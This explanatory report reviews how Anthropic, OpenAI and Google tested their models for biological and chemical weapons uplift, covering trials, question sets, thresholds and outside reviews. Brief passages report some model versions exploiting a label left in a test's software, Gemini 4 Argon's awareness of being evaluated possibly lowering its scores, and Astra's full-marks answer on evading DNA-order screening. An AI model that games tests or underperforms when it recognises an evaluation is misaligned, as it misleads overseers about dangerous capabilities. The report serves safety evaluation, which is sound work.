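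The Opus 4 group scored about 2.5 times as high as the internet group. A plan with 2.5 times the score isn't necessarily 2.5 times as likely to work, because one critical mistake can make a plan fail even if everything else is right. As in the study by Gupta and colleagues, nobody carried out the plans.

By contrast, an earlier Anthropic laboratory study found no evidence that Claude improved participants' performance on basic biology procedures, Último Segundo reports. In the 2024 study, Anthropic gave some participants Claude and others only the internet. Hong and colleagues describe previous hands-on studies, including Anthropic's, as very small or short, so this one could easily have missed a real effect. It also used an older model.

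When Anthropic activated ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4, it said it could "no longer confidently rule out" the model's ability to help people with basic science backgrounds build a weapon. It didn't claim to have shown that such people could now do so.

OpenAI reasoned similarly two months later. Fortune (2025) reported in June that the company expected some of its next models to reach High for biological risk. The article described a danger from people with no scientific background, which goes further than OpenAI's threshold, where the novice has some relevant training. In July OpenAI classified ChatGPT agent as High as a precaution, saying it had no definitive evidence that the product could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

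### How a null result and a precaution can both be right

Participants in the laboratory trial could use Claude Opus 4, the model for which Anthropic had just activated ASL-3. Neither it nor its rivals clearly helped them complete the core tasks. The trial required evidence that the models helped, whereas Anthropic required evidence that Opus 4 was safe without ASL-3, so the trial's result does not show that Anthropic overreacted.

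Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied a novice's chance of success by 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The interval includes 1, which would mean no effect, so the result isn't strong evidence that AI helps novices. It also isn't strong evidence that there is no dangerous effect, which Anthropic needed under the policy it had in 2025 if it wanted to avoid the new safeguards. For example, a company that would act on any model that doubled a novice's chance of success couldn't confidently say that its model falls short, because the interval extends well above 2.

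The two possible errors also differ in how much harm they do. Unnecessary classifiers waste money and obstruct some legitimate scientists, while missing safeguards might contribute to an epidemic. If the second error is a hundred times as harmful as the first, and the safeguards work, adding them makes sense whenever the probability of danger is above 1%, and no trial with nine successes can bring the probability that low.

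The two studies also measured different things, so their results could both be accurate. A model might help someone choose a sensible route and avoid obvious errors on paper, but be of little use when the person's cells die for no visible reason. Another difference is that ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and run code by itself, wasn't among the models that Hong and colleagues listed for their participants.

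Precautionary verdicts can become permanent. If every inconclusive study justifies keeping the safeguards, and almost every affordable study is inconclusive, no evidence will remove them. At the success rates in this trial, a study would need roughly 300 people in each group, four times as many as this one had, for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Each person would need a laboratory for eight weeks, and the models would be out of date before anyone published the results. A company could at least say in advance what upper limit on uplift it would find reassuring, so that a large trial could change its decision.

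### OpenAI's question sets for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI still treats its models as High as a precaution. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the results of four tests for the High threshold, all about laboratory knowledge and fixing failed experiments. OpenAI believes this practical skill is one of the main things novices lack. It set most of the warning scores at roughly the level of an expert who does better than 80% of other experts.

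| Test | Warning score | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting (322 questions) | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published procedures (108 questions) | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Hands-on knowledge (60 questions) | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished procedures (156 questions) | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

OpenAI counts refusals as correct answers because Astra may know the answers it withholds. Counted this way, Astra exceeds three of the four warning scores. The method changes that result only for the 60 questions on hands-on knowledge. Judging by the percentages, Astra answered 38 of these correctly and fully or partly declined 16. It would have needed to know 10 of those 16 to reach the warning score, which seems likely, since it got 38 of the other 44 right. The method also makes models harder to compare, and OpenAI attributes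 most of the large jumps in Astra's scores to its greater tendency to refuse.

As with Anthropic's quick biology tests, a high score doesn't show that the risk is high. OpenAI says further laboratory studies might change its conclusion. It also thinks two of the three tests Astra passed may have become too easy to be informative, and is considering retiring them.

To decide whether a model is Critical, OpenAI looks at whether it can help an expert design something new. Its four current tests ask the model to predict the results of laboratory experiments on proteins or viruses, and three of them use unpublished data from outside scientists. A good score would suggest that the model could reduce an expert's trial and error. Astra reached none of the warning scores, so OpenAI concluded that it wasn't Critical. It came closest on a test by the company Dyno Therapeutics, where it scored 0.528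 against a warning score of 0.600. Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had done almost as well.

That conclusion depends partly on the warning scores for the three newer tests, which OpenAI says it found difficult to set and chose after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. OpenAI has also identified bottlenecks for experts other than design, including creative ideas, which none of the four tests measures directly.

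One of the older Critical tests turned out to be flawed. The model had to pick out the proteins that bind to a target from groups of five, without being told that each group had only one. OpenAI found that some versions of the model had worked this out from a label left in the test's software. Astra itself scored 0%, compared with 7.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Given Astra's other results, the lower score probably doesn't reflect a decline in biological ability. OpenAI has retired the test.

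SecureBio tested Astra independently before its release. Astra scored 57.8% on the virology questions, the highest SecureBio had recorded, but it did no better than its predecessor on questions about human pathogens and worse on a set of advanced biology questions. It improved more clearly on longer tasks. When asked to rebuild biological AI tools from published papers, it reached 83% of their published performance, compared with 69% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also gave the first answer to receive full marks in a test of evading checks on DNA orders, although SecureBio's experts doubted that the approach would be practical.

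All ten tests that OpenAI describes for the category, including the two it is retiring, are about biology, but the verdicts of High and not Critical also apply to chemical weapons.

### Anthropic's verdicts on help for experts

Anthropic's June 2026 statement on Claude Mythos 5 is its most revealing about experts. Anthropic treats the model as having reached CB-1 but judges that it hasn't reached CB-2. It calls the CB-2 decision "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and thinks that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

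These statements are consistent because CB-2 requires a model to replace a scarce specialist, and a model can help a capable team a great deal without doing that. But the finding would have been harder to explain under the older CBRN-4 threshold, because a model that significantly helps well-resourced attackers might well have met it.

According to *RSP Evaluations*, Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic tested earlier in the year, could already give specific information that might save even experts substantial time.

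Anthropic reached the same two conclusions about later models. In July it treated Claude Opus 5 as CB-1 but not CB-2. In September it concluded, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 couldn't functionally replace rare expert talent. It gave only vetted people and organisations direct access to the model.

Anthropic has therefore treated uncertainty differently at its two levels. In 2025, it activated ASL-3 because of doubts about the lower threshold, whereas in 2026 it was uncertain about the upper threshold but judged that the models hadn't reached it. By then, its policy no longer required it to assume that a model had reached a threshold when it couldn't show that the model was safely below it. OpenAI takes a similar approach to Astra, treating it as High as a precaution but requiring evidence that it has reached the Critical threshold before treating it as Critical.

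A practical argument for this is that the models already have the safeguards for the lower level, so moving to the upper one would add less protection than the first step did, and at OpenAI it could halt development. But a novel weapon could potentially do much more harm, which is a reason to demand more certainty before ruling out that risk. A verdict of "not reached" with some uncertainty leaves a smaller margin for error than it would have for a model that failed most of the tests.

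### Google's result for Gemini 4 Argon

Future of Life Institute (2025) recorded in November that Google's model was still below the alert threshold in tests of biological, chemical, nuclear and radiological capabilities. By October 2026, Google was less confident. In its summary of the Gemini 4 Argon tests, quoted by Mowshowitz, it says it can't rule out that the model without safeguards is approaching the CBRN threshold "for biological information risks".

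OpenAI and Anthropic treat their leading models as having reached the lower threshold. Google says only that Argon may be getting close to its own threshold, which is worded differently, and says it has added safeguards in response.

Google named biology in its finding, although its single threshold did not require that detail. The finding gives no sign that chemical, radiological or nuclear capability contributed to the concern. Google may not give the four types of weapon equal attention. In its report on Argon, it titled the weapons part of the section on jailbreak resistance "Chemical & Biological Harm".

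Argon may also have recognised some of the tests. Mowshowitz writes that it was much more aware of being evaluated than earlier models were, and that the evidence on how much this affected the results is mixed. This matters most when a company uses a low score to rule out a danger, because a model that recognises a test may score below its actual ability.

### What each kind of test can show

| Design | What it measures | Main advantage | Main weakness |
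|---|---|---|---|
| Question set | What the model knows or can work out | Fast, repeatable and easy to compare between models | Doesn't show whether a person could use the answers |
| Written plan | Whether people plan better with the model | Covers more of the path to a weapon, with a control group | Nobody finds out whether the plan works |
| Laboratory trial | Whether people do the work better with the model | Includes practical skill and human error | Slow and expensive, and usually too small |
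| Expert red-teaming | What a skilled person can get out of the model | Can find abilities that no prepared question covers | Few testers, often no control group, much reliance on judgement |

Many developers use the same few question sets. Epoch AI, a research organisation, describes the virology set as one of the three most common. Its makers tried to write questions that an internet search couldn't answer. A high score therefore means more than one on a textbook quiz, but the test doesn't measure how much a model helps the person using it.

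Planning trials involve human participants, and experts can judge each stage of their plans, including stages that nobody could ethically rehearse. Gupta and colleagues used such a trial to compare all four kinds of weapon, which would be very hard to do in a laboratory.

A laboratory trial of novices can use a harmless virus because the novices' task is to repeat something that others have already done. Novel weapons have no equally good substitute. Asking experts to create something new and dangerous would itself be hazardous, so researchers have to test parts of the work, such as predicting the result of an experiment that someone has already done safely. The upper thresholds will therefore probably always depend on indirect evidence.

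Red-teaming partly fills that gap, because a specialist can follow up on an unexpected answer and judge whether it would help a real project. But an impressive conversation doesn't establish uplift if the specialist could have done as well without the model. A specialist who corrects the model's errors without thinking about it may also overestimate how much the model would help a beginner.

All four designs rely on assumptions about what stops attackers today. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* argues that these barriers are hard to identify, and that it's even harder to tell whether AI is lowering them. The laboratory trial is the most relevant evidence if the main obstacle is practical skill. But if people with the motive rarely have the expertise to know where to start, a better plan might matter more than the trial suggests.

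Outsiders have begun to check the companies' verdicts, though usually by relying on the companies' own accounts. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* notes that Anthropic depends heavily on tests that need human specialists. The reviewers knew of no automated test for CB-2 newer than the one Anthropic introduced with Claude Opus 4.8 in May 2026. Human-run tests may be the best available for this threshold, but outsiders can't easily repeat them, and the reviewers call for third-party assessment. SecureBio's work on Astra went beyond reviewing published evidence, because SecureBio had access to a version of the model that doesn't refuse dangerous biological requests.
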